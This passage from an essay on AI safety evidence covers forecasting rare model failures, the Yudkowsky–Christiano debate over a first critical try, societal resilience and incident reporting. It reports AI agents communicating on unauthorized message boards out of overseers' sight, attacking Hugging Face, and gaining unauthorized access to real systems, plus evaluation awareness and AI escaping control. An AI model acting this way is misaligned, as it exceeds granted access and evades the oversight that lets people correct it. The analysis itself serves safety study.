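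A failure also enters the safety record only if someone notices and reports it. If a model gives dangerous advice 1,000 times and each case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the developer, the developer has a 37 percent chance of hearing about none of them. Users will usually complain about a model that insults them or deletes their files. They are much less likely to report that it made a subtle mistake in a program they didn't read, or that it helped them with a crime they wanted to commit.

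### Forecasting rare failures

Developers would rather find rare failures before release, but at that stage they can run only thousands of tests, not billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, proposes a way to find them. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. The method estimates the probability of the dangerous answer for each test question, called the question's elicitation probability. This estimate can reveal a danger even if the model never gives the dangerous answer during the test.

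They then look at the questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of questions grows, the worst one tends to get worse in a regular way, so it's possible to extrapolate. Engineers do something similar when they use 30 years of river levels to estimate the worst flood in a century. A made-up example shows the idea:

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability among them | How the developer knows |
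|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | forecast |

In this example, each hundredfold increase in the number of questions halves the number of zeros. A developer who asked each of the 10,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the developer could learn from the forecast that a million questions from users would probably include one that produces the dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, and could fix this before release. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to seek power, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

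This method improves on counting failures because it gets information from tests in which nothing went wrong. Scoring near misses at reactors has the same advantage. But the forecast depends on the later questions being of the same kind as the test questions. Similarly, an engineer cannot use thirty years of river levels to predict what will happen if someone builds a dam upstream. The developer must also specify in advance what behavior to look for, so the method cannot reveal a failure that nobody has thought of.

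### Learning from small failures

Defenders of current practice can also argue that developers do not need a perfect forecast if they release models gradually and correct small failures as they appear. The events of July revealed many such failures. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and began building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. The damage could have been far worse if the same weaknesses had first appeared in a much more capable model.

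However, a small failure helps prevent a larger one only if someone finds it and fixes the cause in time. Greenblatt mentions that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could still communicate this way in July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the danger of advanced AI, thinks trial and error will fail for a deeper reason, which he and Nate Soares explain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). While an AI system is too weak to defeat humanity, people can study its failures and try again. Once a system is strong enough to do so, a serious failure leaves nobody to try again. Engineers therefore have to develop their methods on the weaker systems, and those methods have to work the first time on a system that could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and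 Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair once it is far away.

If they are right, the record so far has very little bearing on the most important question, which is whether the first attempt with a more powerful system will succeed. Every system in the record belongs to the first kind. We would see the same clean record whether that attempt was going to succeed or fail, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1.

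The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that although people may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can deliberately create misaligned models, see which methods detect them, and test whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. Space probes also benefit from tests on the ground, and many probes work.

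The July incidents partly support Christiano, because dangerous behavior appeared while the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. But they don't refute Yudkowsky, who also expects weaker systems to misbehave. The two mainly disagree about whether the remedies will still work on systems that can defeat them. A model that can't escape human control has little reason to behave differently when an opportunity seems to arise, so its good behavior is weak evidence of how a model that can escape would behave. Evaluation awareness makes this worry more concrete, since a model that can recognize a test might also recognize when humans could no longer correct a failure.

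Evidence could narrow the disagreement. Christiano's view would become more plausible if developers predicted how much each remedy would reduce misbehavior in the next, stronger model, and the predictions kept coming true. GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of simulated attacks is discouraging evidence, though OpenAI may have done most of the model's training before it could apply the lessons of July.

### Barriers outside the AI companies

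A different reply is that safety depends on more than the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor many kinds of defense against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider societal resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so one careful company aligning its own models would not be enough. They also think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which would leave more time to strengthen these defenses.

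Resilience makes an incident less likely to escalate. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in July was a barrier to escalation, and AISI has since advised organizations to check outside contributions more carefully. Such barriers are valuable because they do not share all the weaknesses of alignment training and can work even if it fails.

But if resilience has prevented a catastrophe, the clean record would reflect the skill of people who check code, run hospitals and repair computer networks, and is no evidence that AI companies' safety practice works. Resilience could also stop being enough, because a maintainer who can reject one suspicious contribution may not be able to examine thousands of increasingly convincing ones. Yudkowsky would add that a sufficiently capable system would find a way around any defense people could build. Kapoor and colleagues regard this sort of claim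 as a form of technological determinism that ignores the many obstacles between an AI system's abilities and its effects on the world. The record can't settle that dispute either, because no system has yet been capable enough to test Yudkowsky's claim.

### The state of incident reporting

Any estimate based on near misses requires a reasonably complete list of them, and AI companies have only begun to compile one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search can miss cases. After the Hugging Face attack, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

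It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. The larger search is much more reassuring than the first, but it used one of the company's models to look for misconduct by other models. If the reviewer and the models it checks share a blind spot, they could miss the same problem, just as separately written programs can contain the same mistake.

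Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many runs had real internet access and how many of those gave the model a reason to misuse it. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be wrong, because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack a real system.

The cause of an incident is also open to dispute. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet connection in the first three to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains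 how the model reached real systems, but not whether it should have realized where it was and stopped. An organization that classifies such cases as configuration errors may overlook what they have in common with the AISI incident, where internet access was deliberate.

According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies in a separate report. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the worst ones. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations.

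Existing laws only partly cover near misses. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by the harm they lead to, such as a death or major damage to property. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also focuses on incidents that cause harm. It includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it is likely to miss failures that companies don't disclose.

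American reactor operators must report specified faults even when nobody is hurt, and regulators score the more serious ones. Nobody does this regularly for AI. Until someone does, the companies that search hardest for faults and publish the most will tend to look the most dangerous, and outside investigators will depend on the companies for access. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators saw almost no data from outside a single week in July, although the agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May.
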